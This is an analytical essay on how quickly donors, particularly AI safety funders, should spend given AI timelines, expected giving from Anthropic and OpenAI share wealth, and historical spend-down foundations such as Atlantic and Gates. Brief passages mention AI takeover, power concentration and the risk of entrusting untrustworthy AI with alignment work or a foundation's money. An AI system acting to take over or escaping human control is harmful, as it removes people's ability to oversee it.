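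Assuming again a tenfold return and a three-year median, a donor too small to affect total spending on the cause should wait only if that total will grow less than tenfold. Each saved dollar becomes ten, but those ten have an even chance of being useless, so they are worth five dollars on average. If total spending also grows tenfold, each dollar does about a fifth as much good, since 10^0.7 is about 5, and the donor breaks even. Nobody knows how much the new donors will give, or how soon, but tenfold growth is possible for a field with as little money as AI safety.

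MacAskill and Davidson discuss crowding out by new money as one of several counterarguments. They also consider that a richer world may offer donors worse opportunities, and that spending too much could draw in grifters or distort the field.

Manifund also argues for giving now because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn the trust of others. MacAskill distinguishes this kind of preparation from ordinary donations, but Manifund thinks the two are much the same. A grant to a young research group pays for research this year and also helps the group become an organisation that could use far more money in 2029.

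### 5% or 30–50%?

According to Manifund, which saw a draft of Forethought's work, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better. A donor with a $1 billion budget would give $50 million under MacAskill's estimate, or $300–500 million under Manifund's, over about three years and five months.

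If investments return an ordinary 7% and money is useless after AI arrives, the simple formula implies spending 5% over that period for a donor whose median arrival date is about 23 years away, and 30–50% for one whose median is about eight to five years away. So a donor with fairly short timelines can reach Manifund's figure without unusual assumptions. Reaching MacAskill's requires some, and he assumes that returns will be very high and that money will do more good later.

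The gap is smaller in practice than it looks. MacAskill would still fund the good opportunities available now, which he estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars a year across the field. Manifund replies that a donor can easily find more. Its example is US elections, on which it expected people to spend $20 billion in 2026 and probably much more in 2028. That example suits donors spending personal money, because US private foundations can't pay for election campaigns.

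A percentage of the current budget is also a poor guide to how much a fund will spend if that budget is about to grow tenfold. In the example with a three-year boom, the fund spends 185% of its starting capital in three years, yet never spends at a yearly rate above 30% of what it has at the time. Someone who agrees with MacAskill about returns could therefore give away more dollars by 2029 than Manifund asks for.

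A US private foundation may not be able to follow the 5% plan, which spends 5% in total by the end of 2029, because the legal minimum is 5% a year. *When should an effective altruist donate*, an older essay by MacAskill, noted that foundations which spend close to this minimum are in effect assuming that money does at least as much good later. The 5% plan would be much more patient than that. The minimum also applies to the market value of the assets, so it rises with the share price. If a $1 billion foundation's investments earned a tenfold return over three years, its minimum payouts for those years would total about $530 million, more than half of what it started with.

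### Survival, or the quality of the future

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "so bonkers" that he couldn't understand how MacAskill had reached it. In a passage that a commenter quoted under the forum copy of Manifund's reply, Mowshowitz argues that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. By the time their investments pay off, he says, the donor will be dead, or humanity will have lost, or it will be winning and have plenty of funding, and the best chances to make a difference will have passed. He accepts that donors can hedge between possible futures and that people can save for their own use.

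This leaves out the possibility MacAskill cares about most, in which humanity survives but hasn't yet settled what kind of future it will have. Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, explained in the comments that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best ones may be worth more than making survival more likely. His *Better Futures* essays, also summarised by Forethought, discuss how to improve futures in which we survive.

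Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that a typical future after survival is 20% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16% of the best. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to that, while raising the quality of the future by one percentage point adds 0.8 points, four times as much. If a typical future were 80% as good as the best one, the two improvements would be worth the same. A donor who believes the first set of numbers has a reason to keep money for the period after survival is secure, provided that money can still change anything then.

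MacAskill's earlier work gives reasons to doubt that this condition holds for every problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses which challenges people can leave to aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that does what people want. It points to challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. The challenges it lists include AI takeover and mechanisms that concentrate power or lock in one set of values. If a small group seizes power during the intelligence explosion, a donor who saved money to improve the future may have no say in it. So even a donor who cares mostly about quality has to fund some of the work beforehand.

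Other projects take too long to start late. The commenter Denkenberger cites growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics gets much higher close to AGI, so this work has to be well advanced by then.

### Can donors trust AI labour, and will anyone sell it to them?

Manifund disagrees most sharply with MacAskill about control. MacAskill suggests that a donor could let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund thinks that waiting until AI is even better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend the money while people still have some power, and use AI for the many tasks it can already do.

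Waiting for AI to do the work is circular for alignment research, because donors can safely hand that research to AI systems only if the systems are already trustworthy, and the purpose of the research is to make them trustworthy. This is less of a problem for work that people can check. Cotton-Barratt, in another paper summarised by Forethought, distinguishes running alignment experiments from conceptual research that relies on judgement. People can repeat an experiment, but they may not be able to tell whether an AI's judgement about a hard conceptual question is sound. The standard is lower for biodefence or information security, where the AI only needs to be reliable at a specific job.

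AI labour may also not be for sale. AI companies or governments could keep the best systems for themselves, and MacAskill and Davidson themselves worry about a world in which only a small elite has access to superintelligent advice. Even if companies sell access, everyone else will want it for profitable work, which will push up the price. Owning AI shares gives a donor some protection against high prices, since the shares would probably rise at the same time, but it doesn't help if the companies refuse to sell to that donor.

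These doubts affect k, the share of its value that a dollar keeps after AI arrives. If AI labour is trustworthy and available, k could be above 1, and the formula then implies saving everything at any positive return. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and money is otherwise useless, the average k could still be high. But for a donor who thinks AI labour is unlikely to be both trustworthy and available, the first column of the table is the closest match.

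### Binding a later self

A donor who becomes ten or a hundred times richer may no longer want to give the money away, or may want to give it to something else. Dickens cites a figure of about 10% a year for people leaving the effective altruism movement. At that rate, 27% of donors would have left after three years. This yearly loss works like an addition to the hazard rate and raises the best spending rate by about 15 percentage points. For an individual donor, it alone would raise the best spending rate from the 0.1% in the table to 15%.

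A donor can reduce that risk by giving up control of the money now and leaving the spending for later. The strictest method that MacAskill and Davidson discuss is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution limits what it can do. The trustees can then invest the money until it is time to spend it.

A public pledge binds donors much less. *Variously Effective Altruism*, by Mowshowitz, discusses the Giving Pledge, through which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. Peter Thiel had warned Elon Musk that Bill Gates would give Musk's money to left-wing nonprofits, but the philanthropist John Arnold pointed out that signers choose the causes themselves. This keeps other people's values from directing the money, but it also leaves donors free to fund causes later that conflict with the values they hold now. Mowshowitz thinks the underlying fear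 that money will go to causes the donor doesn't believe in is a real one.

Irrevocable transfers also have drawbacks. A constitution written in 2026 has to guide trustees through events that nobody can describe in advance, which makes it harder than usual to choose between strict rules and discretion. If the new body is a US private foundation, the 5% minimum payout also applies, so the donor can't both bind the money and keep nearly all of it invested.

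In a second conversation, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. Delegating to existing grantmakers would also help with the learning problem, since they could practise on a small part of the money while the rest stayed invested.

### Does buying AI shares speed up the danger?

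Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI makes the problem worse, because it gives AI companies more resources to build dangerous systems sooner. How much worse depends on what the donor buys. In a private funding round, the money goes to the company, which can spend it on chips and researchers. When a donor buys listed shares, the money goes to the previous owner. The purchase helps the company only by raising the share price slightly, which makes it cheaper to raise money and pay staff in shares. A $1 billion holding is 0.1% of a company worth $1 trillion, so this effect is probably small. An employee who keeps their existing shares adds even less.

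The conflict of interest may be a bigger problem than the money. A safety funder with most of its capital in AI companies becomes poorer if governments slow those companies down, which some of its grantees may be trying to achieve. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. A funder that follows MacAskill's plan in full would add to both worries, because it would invest in AI companies now and rely on their products later.

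A safety funder could still reasonably own the shares, because they should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when a funder that sees AI as dangerous most needs money. But they work as insurance only if the funder can sell them and spend the proceeds in time, and a funder that waits for the full tenfold gain may get the money too late.

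## Does money expected from AI company shares argue for giving sooner?

Donors who own no AI shares still need to account for giving by people who do. If the founders and employees of AI companies are about to give away billions, they will fund the best projects that still lack money, and any dollar an existing donor saved for those years will have to go to a less good project. Manifund made this argument against MacAskill about very large donors, but it applies to ordinary donors too.

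In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) was considering using savings to give more that December because many employees of the AI company Anthropic share his outlook on charity and looked likely to become rich soon. He imagined a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all this year, or half this year and half next year. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's funding if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

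Comparing the percentages gives a ninefold difference, which is somewhat too high. On the x^0.3 curve, the $100,000 does about 4.6 times as much good this year as next. The saved money would still have to grow to about $460,000 within a year to do as much good.

In the comments, Kaufman said he was thinking more about steady funding than about diminishing returns. A charity can probably do more with $1.2 million followed by $10 million than with $1.1 million followed by $10.1 million, because programmes take time to grow. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is already preparing to grow. Its recipients need mobile phones, so this year it raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

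### Adding other people's money to the model

We can include other donors in the spending formulas by replacing the funder's spending x with x + y, where y is what everyone else spends that year. The good done is then proportional to (x + y)^0.3. The earlier rule now applies to total spending, which should grow by (r − h)/0.7 a year while the funder is spending. If other donors' spending alone exceeds that path in a given year, the funder should spend nothing that year and more in the years before it.

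Suppose a fund has $1 billion, earns 7% a year and faces a 7% annual hazard rate for AI arrival, which puts the median arrival just under ten years away. The best total spending by the fund and other donors is then the same every year. Other donors now spend $100 million a year, and the fund expects that amount to change after two years.

| What others spend after two years | Fund's yearly spending until then | Starting spending rate | Capital left after two years |
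|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, as now | $70 million | 7% | $1,000 million |
| $300 million | $244 million | 24% | $627 million |
| $1 billion | $536 million | 54% | Nothing |
| An even chance of $100 million or $1 billion | $194 million | 19% | $734 million |

In the third row, the fund spends everything before the new donors arrive. Under the earlier formula, which ignores other donors, only a median AI arrival time of less than two years would justify starting that fast. So an expected inflow can change the best spending rate as much as a drastic change in timelines. The results in the first three rows don't depend on how sharply returns diminish, because the fund is only trying to keep total spending steady.

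The last row matters most in practice. If the inflow has a 50% chance of arriving, the fund should nearly triple its spending but still keep most of its money in case no other donors appear.

This resembles Trammell's model, in which the impatient fund spends first and leaves the later years to the patient one. Trammell's patient fund waits by choice, whereas many of the new AI donors have to wait because they can't yet sell their shares. The calculation leaves out how hard it is to use several times as much money at short notice, which would lower the highest rates.

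### How much money there is, and when it can move

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares that employees and others have a right to. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the charitable money into three streams.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. About half the staff have pledged shares too, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity.

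The table values these promises at the $83 offer price and at the record price of $118.86. The shares reached that record on 3 December, according to *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

| Source | Value at $83 | Value at $118.86 | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | $160 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |
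| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $101 billion | No timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $66 billion | $95 billion | By about 17 May 2027 for most staff |

The dates come from lockups, agreements that stop insiders from selling shares for a time after a company lists. The lockups last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders, but both can end earlier, after Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares until their lockup ends.

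Each co-founder sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If they applied their 80% pledge to that cash, together they could give about $1.6 billion, before tax, without waiting for any lockup to end.

Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, but it is an ordinary limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) allows the board to add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price,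 as Canelakes reports, the first addition becomes possible at $124.50 a share, about 5% above the December record.

The other large pool is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. At the $850 billion valuation that others used in May, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. The foundation has committed $25 billion but has set no time frame. It has also promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026.

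### Is $37 billion a year a good estimate?

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much donors would like to spend from these fortunes each year. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) counts $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, a total of $370 billion. She assumes that the donors would like to spend 10% of this a year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors aimed for 15%, the figure would be around $100 billion.

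Her figure for the founders is already out of date, and the Public Benefit Fund did not exist when she wrote. With the December prices in the table and her figure for OpenAI, the same method gives about $575 billion, or $58 billion a year.

The 10% rate is harder to defend than the $370 billion it is applied to. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called 10% plausible but stressed that the true range is much wider. The political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. But Reich's rate is a share of people's whole fortunes, while Ransohoff's is how fast money goes out once donors have set it aside for charity, so Reich's works better as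 a low estimate than as a replacement for the 10%.

Much depends on where donors keep the money before it goes to charities. Employees can give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account that earns them the tax deduction immediately and lets them choose charities later, with no deadline. Reich fears that the money will sit there. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, four times the usual rate for private foundations. Reich answered that this average can hide many accounts that pay out nothing for decades, since the industry doesn't publish figures for each account.

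Berger also suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will become a private foundation, subject to the 5% minimum annual payout. On a $220 billion stake, that would be $11 billion a year, enough to use up the $25 billion commitment in a little over two years.

Reich also gave a reason the estimate could be too low. Donors who believe AI will bring abundance within ten or twenty years should want to spend while there are still needs that money can meet.

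An AI safety funder needs to know what share of this money will reach its own field, but nobody has a good estimate. If the share is 3%, AI safety would gain $1.1 billion a year at $37 billion a year, enough to justify the 54% spending rate in the earlier example. At Reich's rates, it would gain about $110–170 million a year, which would justify a rate below 24%.

### Political windows, seed money and gifts that only some can make

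The May 2026 forum post calling for "unhobbled donors", who are free to give quickly and take risks, added several claims to the crowding argument. Its author, who works on AI safety communications and policy, was confident that donors should give early but less sure how early.

One claim is that political opportunities expire. The post named the 2026 midterm elections and the Trump administration's developing position on AI, and predicted that the events of 2026 would define what candidates run on in 2028. The warning was right about the midterms, which are now over. Most Anthropic employees couldn't have sold their shares in time to influence them.

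Another argument for giving sooner is that the new funders will at first choose from existing organisations, because they will have few staff and writing a large cheque to a proven group is easier than finding founders. A small donor who pays for a group's first year may therefore determine what a much larger donor expands later. This is plausible, but the small donor has to pick well, because most new projects won't attract a larger funder. The post suggested that large funders could reward good early choices by paying rebates to the first donors.

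The post also described gifts that only some donors can make. METR, which tests AI systems, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without compromising its independence. Most AI safety donations are tax-deductible, which limits their use for lobbying, so non-deductible gifts are scarce and useful. US law also caps what one person can give to a political campaign, at $7,000 according to the post, so many donors are more valuable than a few rich ones.

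Anthropic's rules support part of this, because they prohibit using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But the company itself gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so AI wealth is still reaching politics.

Lasting scarcity is a poor reason to hurry, though. If independent or political money will still be scarce in 2028, donors who can supply it will still be needed then, so the crowding argument gives them no reason to spend everything now. Their only reason to do so is that some funding opportunities are closing. The argument for early giving is strongest for work that the new donors will also want to fund.

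### If the money shrinks, goes elsewhere or comes late

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 in the week after they began trading and closed at $106.45 on 30 November. Between that low and the record high on 3 December, the value of the co-founders' pledge rose from about $100 billion to $160 billion, and it could fall as quickly. Donors had also planned around the paper wealth of FTX, another young company, and that money disappeared when FTX collapsed in 2022.

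A fall in AI company valuations could reduce existing funders' money as well as the new money expected from shares. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving's work through Good Ventures, invested early in Anthropic and moved that stake into a nonprofit last year, as Pollard reports. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

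An early giver fares worst if a stall in AI progress causes a crash, because the field would then need money for longer and have poorer donors. This is why the funder in the last row of the spending table keeps $734 million.

So far, though, people have underestimated the inflow. When Kaufman wrote, a prediction market expected Anthropic to list in June 2027, and the valuation under discussion was $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier than that, at about five times the valuation.

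The donors may also have different priorities. Anthropic says its AI safety research mostly happens inside the company, and its main example of what the Public Benefit Fund might pay for is help with AI's effects on jobs. A commenter on Kaufman's post expected the new money to help interpretability research, but not campaigns to pause AI development. If so, donors who favour a pause have less reason to give early than donors who favour interpretability. Another commenter doubted that much money would arrive, having seen few people under 40 give away even millions after a windfall.

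The money could also come too late. Assuming a three-year median for AI's arrival and a constant hazard, there is about a 10% chance that AI arrives before most employees' lockups end in May 2027, and a 20% chance that it arrives before the last of the co-founders' lockups ends in November. If the co-founders' grantees then need another year to hire and start work, the chance that AI arrives first rises to 36%. The risk of a late inflow is a reason for existing donors to give sooner, because nobody else can pay for the work that has to happen before the money arrives.

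Some of the delay is avoidable. The post on unhobbled donors suggested that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving. It also proposed swaps, in which a donor to another cause gives to AI safety now and an AI safety donor gives to that cause later.

### The billion-dollar gift to GiveWell

The clearest case of a funder acting on expected AI wealth is in global health. Late in 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, the charity evaluator. Seven months later it raised that commitment to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

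Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives expected future money from Good Ventures and others as the most important reason for the increase. In its models, global health funders do the most good by keeping total funding smooth over time, the same principle that produced the level totals in the spending example. Coefficient Giving also wanted charities to start growing before larger sums arrived. The announcement doesn't name Anthropic, but says that much of the expected money depends on "some extremely volatile assets". It warns that this money may never arrive and calls the increase a one-off.

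AI timelines were a secondary reason, and they work differently here than in AI safety. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that poor countries need far less help, and money for global health would then do less good. A funder with a fixed sum for that cause should therefore spend it faster when it expects AI sooner, even if it doesn't fear catastrophe. Coefficient Giving also cited Good Ventures' long-standing preference for faster spending. It didn't say how much of the increase came from each of the three reasons, so the gift is much better evidence that expected money can change a budget than that timelines can.

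Coefficient Giving and GiveWell now accept less cost-effective grants. Coefficient Giving lowered its global health threshold from about 2,000 to about 1,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health grants, this means paying up to $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark.

GiveWell made that cut before the $1 billion announcement, so the gift can't have been the only cause. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowers the threshold as its funding projections rise, and estimates that the change may add around $90 million of grants this year. GiveWell also expects substantial new philanthropic money in the coming years. The document doesn't mention AI timelines, and GiveWell's other reasons for growing include cuts to foreign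 aid and a research team that has doubled to 79 people in two years.

A commenter on Kaufman's post objected in 2025 that the largest funders should already be moving money between years until a dollar does as much good in one year as in another. Coefficient Giving has now done some of this in global health, which leaves small donors less to gain from giving early. It concedes that an extra dollar to GiveWell does less good than it did a couple of years ago, but still thinks giving this year is better than waiting until next year, because the programmes need to build capacity.

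AI safety funders can't easily copy the method. Coefficient Giving could increase its commitment nearly sixfold in seven months because GiveWell had the staff to choose the grants and many of the programmes deliver simple goods. Coefficient Giving reports that one grant alone put $212 million into bed nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most AI safety work is research and advocacy, which can't be expanded by buying more of a simple good.

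## How does a foundation plan to spend everything by a set date?

A funder that has decided to spend faster still needs a schedule. The simplest schedule is a series of equal payments, like those on a mortgage, that use up the fund by a chosen closing date.

Suppose a fund with capital C makes a payment P at the end of each year for N years. To cover the payment due in year t, it has to set aside P/(1+r)^t today, because that sum will grow to P by then. The sums for all N payments have to add up to C, which gives:

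P = C × r/(1 − (1+r)^−N)

For a $1 billion fund earning 7% after inflation:

| Years until closing | Yearly payment | Share of opening capital | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $94 million | 9.4% | $1,888 million |
| 10 | $142 million | 14.2% | $1,424 million |
| 5 | $244 million | 24.4% | $1,219 million |
| 3 | $381 million | 38.1% | $1,143 million |

The payments stay level, but each one takes a larger share of what remains. The ten-year fund's accounts look like this:

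| Year | Capital at the start of the year | Payment | Payment as a share of that capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $142 million | 14.2% |
| 6 | $584 million | $142 million | 24.4% |
| 8 | $374 million | $142 million | 38.1% |
| 10 | $133 million | $142 million | 107% |

The same percentages appear in both tables because a ten-year fund with five years to go is in the same position as a new five-year fund. So a funder's spending rate can rise from 14% to 38% without its grants growing. The last payment exceeds 100% because it includes that year's return.

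The formula assumes a steady return, which a closing fund can't count on. A fund with two years left can't wait for the market to recover after a crash, as a perpetual foundation can, so it has to move into safer investments. At a 3% return, the ten-year fund could pay only $117 million a year.

### The Rosenwald Fund

Julius Rosenwald, the head of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, endowed his foundation with Sears shares in 1917. In the late 1920s, when the fund held more than $20 million, he required its trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation* calls the fund the first major American foundation to set an end date.

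Julius Rosenwald argued in a letter, reproduced in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, that long-lived institutions almost always become bureaucratic and that later generations could provide for their own needs. He also told reporters that nobody could predict those needs, according to the Jewish Daily Bulletin.

Rosenwald's rule set a deadline and left the schedule to the trustees. He died in 1932, so they had until 1957, but they finished nine years early. The fund spent $22.5 million in total, including more than $10 million on the education of Black Americans, according to JTA's *Julius Rosenwald Fund Ends June 30* (1948). That is only slightly more than the fund held when Rosenwald set the limit, which isn't surprising because it owned Sears shares going into the Depression.

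### How Atlantic closed

Chuck Feeney founded the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and soon gave it nearly everything he owned. It became the largest foundation to spend all its money and close on purpose.

Atlantic was spending down its endowment before anyone set a closing date. *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010), an evaluation that Atlantic paid Duke University to carry out, describes a 1999 board meeting at which Feeney proposed giving $450 million a year and suggested that the money would last 20 to 30 years. This was optimistic. The endowment had been worth at least $3.5 billion a few years earlier, and at a 7% return that would fund Feeney's proposal for less than 12 years. Lasting 20 years would have required returns of more than 11%. A recession soon made things worse. When John Healy became chief executive in late 2001, he told the board that the figures showed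 it was closing the foundation without ever having decided to.

In 2002, Atlantic's board formally adopted a plan to commit all its money by the end of 2016 and close by 2020. Feeney wanted to see the results in his lifetime, and the trustees worried that their successors would drift from his aims or settle into routine. They also hoped that making large grants right away would start social changes whose benefits would grow faster than investments. One trustee admitted to Proscio that nobody had shown that one big grant today is worth more than five smaller ones later.

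*Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie 2020), Atlantic's own account of its closure, gives the 2002 endowment as "nearly $4 billion" in one chapter and $3 billion in another. Atlantic planned to build up for two or three years, spend about $400 million a year for ten years, and then wind down. That plan was about right, since over 14 years at 7% the formula gives level payments of about $340 million a year on $3 billion or $460 million on $4 billion.

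Atlantic Philanthropies had more trouble keeping to its plan than working it out. Until 2011 it sometimes behaved as if it would last forever, according to its own *2020 Hindsights* (2018), which is based on interviews with staff and board members. It had changed chief executives several times, and it had no final grantmaking plan until 2012. In July of that year it had $2.2 billion left and still had to award $1.3 billion of it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Atlantic Philanthropies Lays Out Strategy for 2016 Wind Down* (2012).

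Caution about investments pushed even more of the spending towards the end. Atlantic's financial model assumed low returns and limited its ability to turn investments into cash. As markets held up, the finance team released money reserved under the model. Any fund with a fixed end date and uncertain returns will face this problem. It can't recover from overspending, so it underspends and then has to give away the surplus in a hurry.

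Atlantic committed $660 million in 2015 and 2016 to one new programme of fellowships for emerging leaders. Proscio, in *Harvest Time for The Atlantic Philanthropies*, found that its large and risky new initiatives were "still in their infancy" when grantmaking ended. The staff who would normally have managed them were leaving. Atlantic funded a project to prepare Californian students for health-care jobs, which needed several organisations to work together for the first time. The responsible officer left a few months later, and the project had problems from the start. Because it was closing soon, Atlantic also paid out most of the five-year grants within 18 months.

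A similar project, to raise capital for health care in poor communities, did much better. The departing officer had arranged for the consultants who helped design it to keep working with the grantee, and other investors eventually put in three times as much as Atlantic did. So a late grant can work if somebody who understands the project stays on.

### Staff and grantees in the last years

Atlantic's staff fell from 124 in 2010 to the equivalent of 21.5 full-time employees in March 2018. The foundation published its severance formula and offered fellowships that paid most or all of a departing employee's salary at another organisation for up to a year. People who left within three months of their planned date still received full severance. Lurie reports that staff liked the terms.

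But Atlantic cut its staff too fast. Programme staff left first, and the foundation then had too few people to monitor the grants those staff had made. It had to create a new monitoring team in late 2015, a year before its last grants. Managers concluded that they could rarely predict staffing needs more than two years ahead, even though they knew the closing date.

Atlantic's closure hurt grantees most where they had relied on it most. Some organisations outside the United States got most of their income from it and had hired staff they couldn't afford without it. Atlantic tried making its final grants conditional on grantees raising money from other donors, but smaller groups mostly found one-off gifts rather than lasting support. In Ireland it encouraged groups with similar aims to merge, but few would do more than work together. Although Atlantic had warned grantees for years that it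 would close, some still expected more money shortly before it did.

The foundation used investments that were hard to sell to pay part of a grant. It owed Cornell University the last $120 million of a $350 million grant, so it handed over private equity holdings worth almost $160 million, and Cornell paid back the difference as the investments produced cash. A funder with shares in private AI companies could do the same, but only with grantees large enough to wait for their money.

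Atlantic closed in September 2020, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2021). Its grants over 35 years came to more than $8 billion.

### The Gates Foundation's twenty years

The Gates Foundation had planned to close within 50 years of its trustees' deaths, and later changed this to 20 years after its founders' deaths. When Gates then set a fixed closing date of 2045, he wrote that there were too many urgent problems for him to keep money that could help people. He also thought the foundation could reach its goals sooner, especially if it gave its partners more certainty.

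AP's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025) put the endowment at $77 billion and Gates's remaining gift at about $107 billion, for a total of about $184 billion. The Gates Foundation (2026) set its yearly budget at $9 billion, the target of a four-year plan. That plan must have begun before Gates chose 2045 as the closing date, so the new date has not yet raised yearly spending above the level already planned.

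A $9 billion annual budget is about 5% of $184 billion. At a 7% return, the $184 billion would earn nearly $13 billion a year, which is more than the budget, so the fund would grow. To spend it all in twenty years at that return, the formula gives level payments of about $17 billion a year. Gates expects to spend more than $200 billion by 2045, but $184 billion could cover $200 billion of spending over twenty years with a return of just 0.8%.

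This caution is reasonable because Gates will hand over his gift gradually. Without the gift, the foundation's own $86 billion (Lake, 2026, *Gates Foundation plans to give away $9 billion in 2026*) would last only about 16 years at this pace. But if returns are ordinary, the foundation will have to either raise its budget a lot or reach the 2040s with a far bigger surplus than Atlantic had.

The foundation is also cutting staff much earlier than Atlantic did. It has capped its running costs at $1.25 billion a year, about 14% of the budget, after projecting that they would otherwise approach 18% by 2030. To stay under the cap, it will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 jobs by that year. That leaves more money for grants, but Atlantic's experience suggests the foundation will need some of those people when its grants get larger. Lake asks who will replace the foundation after 2045, since vaccine and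 disease-eradication work often takes a very long time.

### Has an AI safety funder set a closing date?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, have long said they plan to give away nearly everything while they are alive. In comments that Business Insider published as *Dustin Moskovitz, The Second Youngest Billionaire In America*, Moskovitz called theirs a "burn down" foundation and said they intended to have little left when they die. In their letter on the Good Ventures website, they promise to continue until "the last dollar" is out the door, but they don't give a date in either statement.

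In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate" and that they try to remind themselves to move faster. She said years of rapid AI progress had made the urgency feel real to her, but she didn't explain what rate she meant or connect the urgency to a schedule.

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the couple's fortune at $20 billion, half of it already in the foundation, and their 2025 giving at more than $600 million, or about 3% of the total. The couple are in their early forties. To spend the money evenly over forty years at a 7% return, they would need to give $1.5 billion a year, or 7.5% of today's capital. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell for 2026 suggests they are now much closer to that rate. Still, spending everything within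 a lifetime is a very loose deadline for anyone who expects transformative AI in five or ten years.

No AI safety funder appears to have published a closing date based on when it expects AI to arrive. The nearest case is the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made many small AI safety grants since 2017 and is now distributing its remaining money. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers want to do other work. They plan to oversee up to three-quarters of the balance themselves and give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They chose not to pass on the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

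### When nobody knows the date

Atlantic knew its deadline 14 years in advance and still ran short of time. A funder that treats AI's arrival as a deadline has a harder problem, because it has to guess the date.

Suppose a $1 billion fund earns 7%, expects its money to be useless once AI arrives, and puts the median arrival five years away with a constant hazard rate. It could follow one of these rules:

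- **Five-year plan:** spend everything in five equal payments, finishing at the median date.
- **Fixed share:** spend 16.8% of what remains every year, the best constant rate for a five-year median.
- **Plan with a reserve:** spend $750 million in five equal payments and keep $250 million invested. If AI hasn't arrived after five years, spend 16.8% of the reserve each year from then on.

The table shows each fund just after its payment at the end of year 3 and at the end of year 12.

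| Rule | Spent by year 3 | Left if AI comes then | Spent by year 12 | Left if AI has not come by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | $732 million | $441 million | $1,219 million | Nothing |
| Fixed share | $456 million | $734 million | $1,217 million | $290 million |
| Plan with a reserve | $549 million | $637 million | $1,224 million | $170 million |

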